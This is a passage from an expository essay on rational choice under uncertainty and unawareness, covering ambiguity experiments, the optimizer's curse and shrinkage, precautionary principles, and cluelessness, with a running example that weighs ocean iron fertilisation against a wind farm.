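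According to Albarrán and colleagues, two studies from 1996 found that people disliked vague outcomes, but studies from 2002 and 2005 found that people preferred them. In 2015, when Eichberger and colleagues hid the prize for an Ellsberg bet in an envelope, fewer people preferred the bet with known odds.

In a 2016 experiment by Eliaz and Ortoleva, the contents of an urn could determine both the chance of winning and the size of the prize. When only the chance was uncertain, 11 per cent of people chose the more uncertain option. When the prize was uncertain too, more than half of those who had earlier chosen the known option switched.

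People might switch even without liking uncertainty. Suppose an urn holds 60 balls, and the number of winning balls is also the prize in dollars. With 30 winning balls, the expected payoff is ½ × $30 = $15. If the urn is equally likely to hold 0 or 60 winning balls, the expected payoff is ½ × $0 + ½ × $60 = $30. Both urns have the same average number of winning balls, but the uncertain one has twice the expected payoff because the largest prize comes with the best chance of winning it.

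Even in Alicante, the experimenters withheld only the size of a payment. Every student knew that a lottery would pay between €0 and €15 and have no other effect. A policy-maker who puts iron in the ocean can't rule out other effects, so the students' optimism is weak evidence of how people would react to a possible harm that nobody had thought to list.

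## Do poorly understood acts turn out worse than they look?

The experiments show how people feel about acts they don't understand, but not whether such acts tend to go badly. If schemes like the iron usually fell short of their estimates, the policy-maker would have a reason for caution that does not depend on its attitude to ignorance. An agent that only maximised expected utility would lower its estimate for the iron, and might then choose the wind farm.

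### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given project average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen project will still, on average, be worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to be chosen if the firm overestimated it.

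The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project. On average, the best project's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

If three projects are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for other numbers of projects, which rise from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten. This bias, called the optimizer's curse, is weaker when the projects really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values are two standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.21. The original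 paper gave 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Errors that affect every option equally do not change which one looks best. If a company compares several ways to develop an oil field and overestimates the amount of oil, all the plans may look too good, but none gains an advantage over the others.

The curse affects poorly understood acts more because their estimates have larger errors. Suppose the wind farm and the iron are in fact both worth 30, and the policy-maker's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 5 for the wind farm and 20 for the iron. Each project is equally likely to have the higher estimate. When it does, its estimate is too high on average by about 1 for the wind farm and about 15 for the iron.

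### How to correct an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent would have expected before the analysis. Let m be the average true value of comparable acts, and τ² the variance of their true values. The analysis produces an estimate y, which is the act's true value plus an error with variance s². If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of a true value v proportional to

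exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(y − v)² / 2s²)

This is highest where (v − m)/τ² = (y − v)/s². The density is also normal, so its peak is its average. Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (y − m)

The agent starts from the average for comparable acts and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The table uses an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for comparable acts.

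| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Fraction of the distance kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood act | 10 | 5 | 100/125 = 0.8 | 8 |
| Poorly understood act | 20 | 20 | 100/500 = 0.2 | 4 |
| Well-understood act that looks bad | −10 | 5 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Poorly understood act that looks bad | −20 | 20 | 0.2 | −4 |

Of the first two acts, the poorly understood one looked twice as good as the other, but after the correction it is worth half as much. Its estimate would have to be 40 for the two to be worth the same.

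The ranking of the last two rows also reverses, this time in favour of the poorly understood act. Shrinkage lowers estimates that are above the average for comparable acts and raises those below it, so it does not always count against poorly understood acts.

If all the acts have the same average, variance and error, the correction leaves their order unchanged. The agent still chooses the same act but expects less from it, and may decide that even the best one isn't worth doing. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments that compare treatments with equally noisy results, and found that the uncorrected estimates were best for picking a winner. To predict how well the winner will do, they recommend a correction when the treatments are similar, but not when one is far better than the rest.

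Shrinkage also undervalues acts that really are exceptional. If a poorly understood act is truly worth 30, its estimate will be 30 on average, and the correction in the table will reduce that to 6. Few acts in the comparison group are that good, so the correction still reduces errors across the group.

Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get the probability distributions for this calculation, and considers an alternative that needs none. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value. For each act, it divides the gap between the estimate and that minimum by the estimate's typical error, and it chooses the act with the largest result. With a minimum of 0, the results are 10/5 = 2 for the first act in the table and 20/20 = 1 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. With a minimum of 8, they are (10 − 8)/5 = 0.4 and (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6, so it chooses the second. The agent doesn't need a comparison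 group, but its choice depends on a minimum that it may find just as hard to justify.

### Grant and Quiggin's case for precaution

The optimizer's curse arises even if the errors for each act average zero. For poorly understood acts, the errors may not average zero, because analysts leave things out. Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* that if most surprises are unpleasant, a risk analysis that covers only known risks will understate the harms of acts that are open to unknown ones, and an agent that relies on it will choose such acts too often. They interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb that offsets this bias.

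An agent can't list what it has overlooked, but it can learn from experience that it overlooks things. In a companion paper, *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), Grant and Quiggin describe two ways to reach that conclusion. The agent has discovered new possibilities before, so it can expect to discover more. It can also see that other people overlook things, and it has no reason to think it is an exception. Both papers appeared in journals in 2013.

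These arguments support the claim that surprises will happen, but not that they will be bad. To reach that further conclusion, Grant and Quiggin assume that the agent has had unpleasant surprises in similar decisions. They offer no data on how common such surprises are.

The strong form of Grant and Quiggin's principle applies when the agent has a secure option, which it believes is free of surprises. The agent then rejects every act that might bring a surprise bad enough to leave it worse off than the secure option would. Grant and Quiggin show that this does better than choosing the act that looks best in the agent's analysis if and only if that act is actually worth less, on average, than the secure option.

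That condition is stricter than "most surprises are unpleasant", and it can fail even when every surprise is unpleasant. Suppose ten projects each look 40 better than doing nothing, but two of them each cause an unlisted harm. If each harm is 300, the ten projects are worth −20 each on average, and a policy-maker who rejects them all is better off. If each harm is 100, they are worth 20 each on average, and rejecting them all is a mistake.

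The strong form even rules out a study of the risks, because the agent would lose the cost of the study if it then abandoned the project. Grant and Quiggin therefore propose a modified form, which allows an act if the agent has a fallback that limits the loss. Suppose a project looks worth 30 and a study that would reveal any serious hazard costs 5. The agent gains 25 if there is no bad surprise and loses 5 if there is. Grant and Quiggin prove that such an agent does better with the modified form if a bad surprise is less likely than not. With these numbers, it does better as long as the probability of a bad surprise is below 5/6.

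Their companion paper applies the same reasoning to research funding and reaches the opposite conclusion. A funder is choosing between a development project with predictable results and several research projects, all of which look worse on their foreseeable results. But Grant and Quiggin assume that unforeseen discoveries can only add to a project's value, so the funder may do better to choose research despite a limited expected loss. If the best research project looks 10 worse than development but discoveries add 25 to its value on average, it is 15 better on average. In both applications, the advice follows from an assumption about whether surprises will be good or bad.

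### When are surprises likely to be bad?

Changes to a well-tuned system are more likely to disappoint. Engineers who have spent years adjusting a machine have probably made most of the changes that would improve it. Berman and colleagues make a similar assumption about companies that test changes to a well-optimised product, and expect most of those changes to make no difference. This is a reason to expect little improvement rather than to fear harm.

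Natural selection can also tune a system. Species in an ecosystem adapt to one another, and a newcomer can harm them. In 1935, officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they poisoned many of the native animals that ate toads.

The policy-maker has some reason to expect similar trouble from iron. But natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, not oceans that store carbon, so the present ocean need not be the best one for the policy-maker's purpose. A system may also be adapted to conditions that no longer hold. If a fishery is already collapsing as the water warms, leaving things alone does not restore it to a state that worked.

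A second reason to expect bad surprises is that the people who propose an act often write its analysis, and they may leave out harms. Grant and Quiggin model a developer who receives the benefit of a project while the public bears any damage. If the regulator approves projects that nobody has studied, the developer has no reason to pay for a study, because it could only lead to rejection. The project's harms are then more likely to be left out than its benefits. If the regulator instead rejects unstudied projects, the developer has a reason to pay for a study, so Grant and Quiggin read the precautionary principle as a rule about who has the burden of proof. When opponents of an act write the analysis, the policy-maker should expect them to have missed some of its benefits.

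*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, compares the forecast and actual costs of 258 large transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 per cent (about 45 per cent for rail and 20 per cent for roads). They argue that promoters deliberately underestimated costs to get their projects approved. If so, the overruns are evidence of biased forecasts more than of unforeseen events, but a government can correct for them whatever their cause.

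Surprises can also be good. In 1928, a mould contaminated one of Alexander Fleming's culture plates and killed the bacteria around it, which led to penicillin. Researchers at Pfizer were testing sildenafil as a treatment for angina when they noticed that it caused erections, and the company later sold it as Viagra. Neither these stories nor the cane toads show how often surprises are good or bad, because people remember the surprises that mattered.

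They do suggest that an agent can welcome surprises when it can keep the good ones and discard the bad ones. Fleming could have thrown the plate away if the mould had done nothing useful. Grant and Quiggin's assumption that discoveries never reduce a project's value is reasonable in such cases, but the policy-maker can't discard the results of pouring iron into the ocean.

### What if the risk calculation is wrong?

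An analyst may have listed a disaster and still have got its probability wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

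Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. That makes the total risk about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. In a forecast of an asteroid's path, the theory might be Newton's laws, and the model specifies which planets to include. Ord and colleagues cite several error rates to show that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure:

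- Researchers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.
- Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, although lives depend on the calculation.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or transcription.

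Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overestimated the risk, but only for ordinary probabilities. If the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other probability is higher, so doubts about the argument raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubts lower an estimate that is very close to 1. This resembles shrinkage, since the agent moves an extreme estimate towards what it would believe without the argument.

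The correction matters only when the stakes are enormous. Suppose analysts give the iron a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster worth −1,000,000. Raising that chance to one in a million lowers the scheme's expected value by about 1, much less than its lead of 10 over the wind farm. If the disaster is worth −100,000,000, the same correction lowers the expected value by about 100, and a policy-maker with no special attitude to ignorance rejects the scheme. A benefit of the same size and probability would need the same correction, which would count in the iron's favour.

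The result also depends on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is hard to estimate. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Still, a policy-maker can't avoid the question by asking for a smaller number in the report. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody's reasoning is that reliable, so the chance of an error matters far more than the figure. A second, independent argument for safety would help more than a smaller number, because both arguments would have to fail.

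### Which acts are comparable?

All these corrections rely on a reference class, the group of cases the agent treats as comparable. For the iron, it could be previous attempts to alter an ecosystem, schemes for removing carbon dioxide, or proposals that had already succeeded in small trials. Suppose the true values in the group have a standard deviation of 20, and the error in the policy-maker's estimate of 40 has a standard deviation of 40. The corrected estimate then lies a fifth of the way from the group's average to 40. Comparable wind farms have averaged 30, so the estimate for the wind farm needs no correction.

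| Average of the reference class | Corrected value of the iron | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Wind farm |
| 20 | 24 | Wind farm |
| 27.5 | 30 | Either |
| 40 | 40 | Ocean iron |
| 60 | 56 | Ocean iron |

The variation within the group matters too. If the average is 0 but the standard deviation is 80 instead of 20, the policy-maker keeps four-fifths of the distance between the average and its estimate. It then values the iron at 32 and chooses it. There is less reason to distrust a promising estimate when past results varied widely than when they were consistently mediocre.

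Companies that run many online experiments have enough past results to estimate these figures. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior. The policy-maker has only a few loosely comparable cases, and may prefer to set bounds on how large the iron's unlisted effects could be, as Dominitz and Manski suggest.

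The policy-maker should correct its estimate only if its analysis ignored how comparable acts turned out. If it already took their record into account when it arrived at 40, lowering the estimate for the iron because such acts tend to disappoint would count the same evidence twice.

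## Is extra caution rational, and does it also apply to doing nothing?

Suppose the policy-maker has shrunk its estimate for the iron to allow for the record of comparable schemes, and still arrives at 40, against 30 for the wind farm. The utilities already reflect any ordinary risk aversion. If the policy-maker still rejects the iron because it doesn't understand the scheme, it gives up 10 on average. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on the alternative, since the policy-maker may not understand the effects of doing nothing any better.

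### Tom's doubts

Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Cautiousness*, describe a man called Tom who faces an unfamiliar choice. Tom accepts Savage's theory, so he works out his utilities, considers everything he knows that might be relevant, and settles on the probabilities that fit best. He then hesitates, because these probabilities feel like little more than a guess. He realises he could have arrived at the same ones with much more information, and his expected utilities would have been identical, but he feels he should be more cautious when he knows less. He could assign probabilities to the different probabilities he might have used, but he would probably be even less sure of those.

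Defenses of extra caution usually start from Tom's worry that by giving a precise probability, he would claim more knowledge than he has. Compte and Postlewaite respond by asking when a cautious rule would serve him better on average, without assuming that he has a special dislike of uncertainty.

In their model, one option is easy to evaluate, and Tom's estimate of the other contains a random error. A naive rule is to pick the option with the higher estimate. A cautious rule is to pick the difficult option only if its estimate is ahead by some margin. If the distributions are normal, the ideal margin is

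margin = (s² / τ²) × (d + λτ²/2)

Here s² is the variance of the error, τ² is the variance of the true difference between the options, d is the easy option's average advantage in decisions of this kind, and λ measures risk aversion. The table uses s = 20 and τ = 10.

| Average advantage of the easy option (d) | Risk aversion (λ) | Ideal margin | Choice if the difficult option is ahead by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
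| 0 | 0 | 0 | Difficult option |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | Easy option |
| 0 | 0.02 | 4 | Difficult option |

In the first row, Tom needs no margin, however large his error. In the second, the margin has the same effect as shrinkage, because difficult options have tended to be worse. In the third, the margin comes from ordinary risk aversion about the uncertainty that remains after he has made his estimate. In this model, a policy-maker who has allowed for both shrinkage and risk aversion has no further reason to reject the iron.

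The cautious rule is more useful to someone who can't make the correction. Compte and Postlewaite point out that an agent needs a reference point to move an estimate towards the average, and someone guessing the number of coins in a jar may have no idea what a normal number would be. Tom might still learn from experience that he does better when he demands a clear margin, even if he doesn't know any of the variances. The margin then replaces the correction, so he shouldn't apply both.

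### When more is at stake

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends a kind of caution that isn't just a matter of correcting an estimate. In one example, a doctor thinks each of two patients has a ⅔ probability of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the first patient's tests support that figure, but the second patient's tests contradict each other. If the doctor maximises expected utility, she must recommend the same treatment to both. Hill thinks she could reasonably be more cautious with the second. He proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence an agent should have in a belief before relying on it.

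Hill represents confidence with a series of sets of priors, each inside the next. The smallest may contain only the agent's best guess, and the larger ones add priors that the agent is less willing to rule out. The stakes determine which set the agent uses. The agent can then apply the maxmin rule to that set, or choose one act over another only if the first is better under every prior in the set.

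Suppose the policy-maker's best guess is that the iron works with probability ½ in each climate, but it is much more confident that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It gives s₁ a probability of ½ throughout. The table shows its values per unit of spending under the maxmin rule.

| Scale of the decision | Probabilities of success considered | Ocean iron | Wind farm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
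| A small bay | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | Ocean iron |
| A coastal region | 0.4 to 0.6 | 32 | 30 | Ocean iron |
| A whole ocean | 0.2 to 0.8 | 16 | 30 | Wind farm |

An agent that used a single set for everything would make the same choice at every scale. A set wide enough to make it careful with an ocean would also make it too timid to bet a dollar. Hill's agent avoids this, but it has to decide what counts as one decision. Otherwise it could approve treating a thousand small bays, one at a time, and end up treating an ocean it would have refused to treat all at once.

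Hill also answers a traditional argument for precise probabilities, the Dutch book. A bookmaker offers to buy or sell bets at whatever prices the agent names. If those prices don't follow the laws of probability, the bookmaker can combine bets so that the agent loses whatever happens. Hill objects that the argument assumes the agent will buy and sell each bet at the same price. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. An agent might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and refuse to sell the bet for less than $800,000. The bookmaker can't exploit that gap. Hill also sees nothing irrational in the agent paying more than 10 cents, the same fraction of the prize, if the bet pays only $1.

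An agent can be cautious without exposing itself to a guaranteed loss, but it could still have problems when it makes several decisions in sequence.

### Refusing free information

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew one party would win, and also if he knew the other would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. Someone who rejects this reasoning may want different things before and after learning a fact.

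In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), the working version of an article they published in 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this makes ambiguity aversion irrational. Their examples carry over to Ellsberg's urn with its $100 prizes, where a maxmin agent chose bet 4 (black or yellow), which has a ⅔ chance of winning, over bet 3 (red or yellow), whose chance could be as low as ⅓.

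Suppose someone offers to tell the agent, before it chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins either way. If not, the agent must choose between red and black. After the agent updates each of its priors, the probability of red is between ⅓ and 1, and that of black is between 0 and ⅔. The agent therefore chooses red, which gives it the same payoffs as bet 3. From its original point of view, the free information has reduced its chance of winning from ⅔ to as little as ⅓, so it would pay up to $33 not to hear the information.

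An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can do even worse. It might pay $1 to postpone its choice, planning to bet on black, and then switch to red. It ends up with the payoffs of bet 3 minus $1, although it could have had bet 3 for free.

The agent could instead force itself to follow its original plan, but then money it has already spent can affect its choice. Suppose it starts with no prize on yellow and can add one for $30. With the extra prize, betting on black is worth $67 − $30 = $37, which is more than the $33 from betting on red without it. So the agent pays, and if the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black. If the extra prize had cost $35, the agent would have turned it down and bet on red. In both cases it learns that the ball isn't yellow and faces the same two bets, but its choice depends on whether it paid for a prize it can no longer win.

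The objection also applies to ignorance aversion. Suppose the oil trader who prefers the horse in both pairs of bets is told only that exactly one of the two original bets will win. She can't keep both preferences, because only two possibilities remain and her preferences favor betting on opposite ones. But Ghirardato's agent avoids this conflict as long as any news only rules out some of its coarse states, because it satisfies the sure-thing principle for those states.

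Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, which counts a choice as rational if the agent wouldn't regret it after someone explained its implications. They think anyone would be embarrassed to turn down free information. They suggest people make Ellsberg's choices because they carry over a habit from situations where somebody might be manipulating the odds. That would make caution sensible when a developer with something to hide supplies the figures for the iron, but not when the uncertainty comes only from the ocean.

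### Can a cautious agent live with the consequences?

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, accepts the calculations but not the embarrassment. He explains that an agent can't fully have all three of the following:

- It can have any attitude to ambiguity.
- It can judge its remaining options only by what may still happen.
- It can always carry out the plan it thought best at the start.

An agent that keeps the first two will sometimes change its mind, and if it knows this, it has a reason to restrict its later choices. Siniscalchi argues that such an agent isn't averse to information as such, because the news would do no harm if the agent could commit to betting on black before hearing it.

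He supports this with a case in which information is useful. Suppose that, without information, the agent must choose between "red or yellow" and "black alone". If it learns whether the ball is yellow, it can collect $100 on yellow and otherwise still choose between red and black. An agent that could commit to black would turn a $33 bet into a $67 bet. But if it can't control its later choice, it will choose red and gain nothing from the information.

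This is a good defence against the charge of incoherence, but a government that avoids a free study because it distrusts its own reaction still goes without the study. Siniscalchi replies that only the agent can decide whether that loss is acceptable, provided it has thought the matter through. He is more doubtful about agents whose beliefs depend on their earlier plans, although he doesn't find the example about money already spent compelling.

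A different method of updating can remove the conflict in one case but create it in another. Hill (2019) suggests in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* that an agent may have reason to drop priors that made what it has just observed very improbable. Suppose the urn agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and drops every prior that gave this a probability below ⅔. After updating, the remaining priors give black a probability of at least ½ and red at least ⅓, so the agent bets on black, as it planned with bets 3 and 4. But an agent that began with bets 1 and 2 planned to bet on red, and it now prefers black.

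In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) proposes dropping a different assumption, that the agent can rank every pair of acts. The agent prefers one act to another only if the first is better under every prior the agent considers reasonable. It can then update each prior separately without contradicting its earlier preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude this approach from their criticism. In *Rejoinder*, their 2009 reply to commentators, they also grant that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

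An agent with no preference still has to choose, and Nehring argues that it shouldn't pick arbitrarily. In his example, Blaise is deciding whether to adopt one of many rival religions. If some god exists, a secular life is worth −10, the right faith 9 and a wrong one −11. If there is no god, a secular life is worth 0 and any faith −1. Each faith looks attractive when considered alone, because he could gain 19 by adopting it and lose at most 1. But if there are 100 faiths and Blaise chooses one at random, he can expect −10.8 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does. Both are worse than a secular life. To prefer one faith, he would have to think its god more probable than the others, and he has no evidence for that.

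A policy-maker who picks one of a hundred ocean schemes because it might have a large unlisted benefit makes the same kind of mistake as one who rejects a scheme for fear of an unlisted harm that every other option is just as likely to cause.

### Four columns instead of two

Caution about poorly understood acts faces another difficulty, which doesn't depend on the agent learning anything. Suppose the policy-maker splits s₁ into "factor present", where the iron yields 100, and "factor absent", where it yields 20. It splits s₂ in the same way, into 60 and −20, and treats all four new states as equally likely. Each state now allows only one payoff, so the worst-case value of the iron is the average of 100, 20, 60 and −20, which is 40. Before the split it was 0. The policy-maker therefore switches from the wind farm to the iron, although it thinks each payoff is as likely as before.

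| Value of the ocean scheme | Two states | Four states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with even odds | 40 | 40 |
| Worst-case rule | 0 | 40 |
| Ignorance aversion, with 50 in φ | 25.5 | 40 |
| Maxmin, allowing any probability of success | 0 | 0 |

A defender of the worst-case rule can answer that going from two states to four adds an assumption. The policy-maker used no probabilities within s₁ before, but now assumes that the factor is present half the time. If it found this out from measurements, it has learned something important and should value the scheme differently. If it chose ½ only because it had no better idea, it has no justification for the higher value.

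Walker and Dietz can't give this answer, because their agent already assigned even odds within each state and its value still rises from 25.5 to 40. They would say that the agent can now explain the iron's success, which it couldn't do before. That is plausible if the factor is an ocean current, but not if "factor present" is just another name for "the iron works well".

The distinction between a factor that can be measured from a ship, such as a current, and a mere label for success isn't always clear. Scientists can define some factors that they can't yet measure, such as the future abundance of a particular microbe. Naming the microbe helps a research team know where to look, but doesn't by itself make the scheme safer.

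Whether the wind farm counts as fully understood also depends on how the states are described. It does here only because each of the chosen states happens to determine its payoff. If the policy-maker merged s₁ and s₂ into a single state, "the climate, whatever it is like", the wind farm would yield {40, 20} and its worst-case value would drop from 30 to 20.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, assume that an agent's current value for an act equals the value it expects to assign after describing the act in more detail. They report a related principle from Steele and Stefánsson, that a rational agent shouldn't expect its ranking of options to change as it becomes aware of more. An ignorance-averse policy-maker can violate both. If it is sure that scientists will soon identify the factor, and expects the odds to remain even, it knows it will value the iron at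 40 and prefer it to the wind farm. Yet today it values the iron at 25.5 and chooses the wind farm.

When a policy-maker decides for millions of people, its discomfort at not having an explanation is a weak reason to choose a project that it expects to be worse for them. It could reply that understanding an act is worth something in itself, as a passenger may feel happier on a plane after learning why planes stay in the air. But that comfort is an additional benefit and doesn't make a crash less likely.

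The last row of the table shows a kind of caution that stays the same when the description changes. A policy-maker that won't rule out any probability of success values the scheme at 0 whether it uses two columns or four. It is cautious because it lacks evidence about the odds, and relabelling the columns doesn't provide any. This lack of evidence is a better basis for extra caution than a dislike of unexplained payoffs, because Hill's principle applies to it.

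### When the default is poorly understood

A policy-maker who leaves the ocean alone doesn't have to predict what adding iron would do, but still has to predict what will happen as the water grows warmer and more acidic. All of this may therefore favour doing nothing less than it seems to.

People can easily overlook this when they measure every option against doing nothing. Suppose that without intervention, climate damage will be either 100 or 20, and nobody knows which. A cooling scheme would bring the damage to 40 in either case.

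| | Severe warming | Mild warming | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | −20 | −100 |
| Cooling scheme | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Cooling scheme, compared with doing nothing | +60 | −20 | −20 |

If the policy-maker applies the worst-case rule to the total damage, it chooses the cooling scheme. If it applies the rule to the last row, it does nothing, because doing nothing scores 0 by definition and the scheme's worst score is −20. The subtraction assigns all the uncertainty about the climate to the scheme, the only option that would remove it. Under expected utility with even odds, the scheme is better by 20 in both cases.

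Nehring takes from Truman Bewley the idea that an agent may be unable to rank two acts because one is better under some of its priors and worse under others. Bewley gives the default an explicit role in such cases by assuming inertia, meaning that the agent leaves the default only for an act that is better under all of its priors.

Suppose the policy-maker thinks the probability that the iron works is between 0.2 and 0.8. The ocean scheme is then worth between 16 and 64, compared with 30 for the wind farm, so neither is definitely better. The policy-maker builds the wind farm if it is the default, but continues with the iron if an earlier government has already committed to it. Two governments with identical beliefs and values can therefore make different choices because of what their predecessors did.

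Inertia does protect an agent from a series of swaps that leaves it definitely worse off. Suppose the policy-maker has a wind farm with a subsidy worth 5. Without inertia, it might swap this for the iron, since it has no preference between them, and later swap the iron for a wind farm without the subsidy. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but after both the policy-maker has lost 5 for certain. An agent with inertia avoids this loss because it switches only to acts that are definitely better.

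That is a reason to have some rule about when to switch, but it doesn't show which starting point is right. The default for the ocean could be the present rate of emissions, the emissions that governments have already promised, or an ocean without human interference, which no longer exists. Stopping can also be drastic. If a government had been cooling the planet with reflective particles for decades, ending the programme suddenly could cause rapid warming.

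In Compte and Postlewaite's model, people tend to stay with the status quo because it is usually easier to evaluate. This suggests that a default deserves an advantage when it is easier to evaluate than the alternative. A commuter, for example, has good reason to want clear evidence before leaving a familiar route. But a default that is heading into unfamiliar conditions doesn't have that advantage. A policy-maker can be as uncertain about an ocean at a temperature nobody has recorded as about an ocean with added iron.

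### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because they forbid every option, including inaction. A regulator that delays a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves others without treatment. If it must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, it may neither approve the drug nor delay it. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they concentrate on some dangers and neglect others.

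The objection succeeds against a rule that examines one act at a time and rejects it if it could end badly. Once the table has a residual state, every act could end badly, so the rule rejects them all. But many cautious rules compare the options. The worst-case rule and minimax regret always select at least one act from a finite list, however bad the options are. Grant and Quiggin's strong principle applies only if there is an option that the agent believes is free of unpleasant surprises.

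The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered another reply in 2006, using John Rawls's conditions for when worst-case reasoning is justified. The agent must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what it can guarantee, and have alternatives that could turn out unacceptably. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that a critic can't block every option by inventing a disaster for each. The wind farm guarantees at least 20, so a policy-maker could reject the iron if it had little use for a payoff of 100 and found −20 intolerable. Sunstein himself accepted a limited precautionary principle for catastrophes.

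These replies remove the contradiction in precaution, but they also mean that it no longer automatically favors inaction. Under a comparative rule, a policy-maker has to examine the worst possible results of inaction as carefully as those of the iron, and may find that inaction is the less cautious choice.

### Effects too distant to foresee

Some philosophers think the problem is far more general, because even familiar acts have enormous consequences that nobody can predict. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, not knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can change which people exist in later centuries by affecting who meets whom and when they have children. Lenman argued that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and so a poor guide to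 which act has the best consequences overall.

A natural answer is that the unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might have led to a tyrant, but so might killing her. If the unforeseen effects of two acts are equal on average, the agent can ignore them, and the iron is still better by 10. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely.

Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that in some cases an agent can reasonably treat the unknown effects of acting and not acting as balanced. When someone helps a stranger across the road, for example, every way that helping could lead to disaster is matched by a way that not helping could. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, the agent has specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and can't tell how they compare. Saving children's lives in a poor country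 may change the size of its population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would help later generations and that it would harm them.

In the complex case, not knowing which option has the better unforeseen effects is different from knowing that those effects balance out. Suppose the policy-maker can say only that the unforeseen effects of the iron, compared with those of the wind farm, average somewhere between −50 and 50. Adding the iron's foreseeable lead of 10 puts its overall lead between −40 and 60, so an agent like Bewley's can't rank the two. If a new study raised the foreseeable lead by 5, the range would become −35 to 65, and the agent still couldn't rank them. If the unforeseen effects were known to cancel exactly, any foreseeable lead would be enough to rank the iron first.

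Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of 2025 essays that unawareness puts agents who care impartially about all consequences in this position for almost every decision. They have thought of only a small and possibly biased sample of what could happen, so they have no grounds for assuming that the possibilities they have missed balance out. He concluded that such agents should often suspend judgement about which option is better.

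Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can roughly estimate the value of what they haven't thought of, which supports the opposite conclusion. But such estimates rely on a record of past surprises, and nobody has a record of how acts turn out over a thousand years, so their argument is much weaker over that timescale. It is stronger for an agent responsible mainly for the next few decades, or for particular people, as a doctor is for her patients.

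Even if DiGiovanni is right, it doesn't follow that an agent should avoid the iron. The distant effects of the wind farm and of doing nothing are just as hard to trace, since either would also change who is born. A policy-maker that combined DiGiovanni's conclusion with Bewley's inertia would almost always keep doing what it was already doing, but it would have no more reason to think the default's distant effects are good than to think the iron's are bad.

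## When should an agent test, wait or ask before acting?

Before choosing between the iron and the wind farm, the policy-maker could try the iron in a small area, wait for other people's research, or consult someone with more experience. Even an agent with no aversion to ambiguity or ignorance can have good reason to do one of these things.

### What is a pilot worth?

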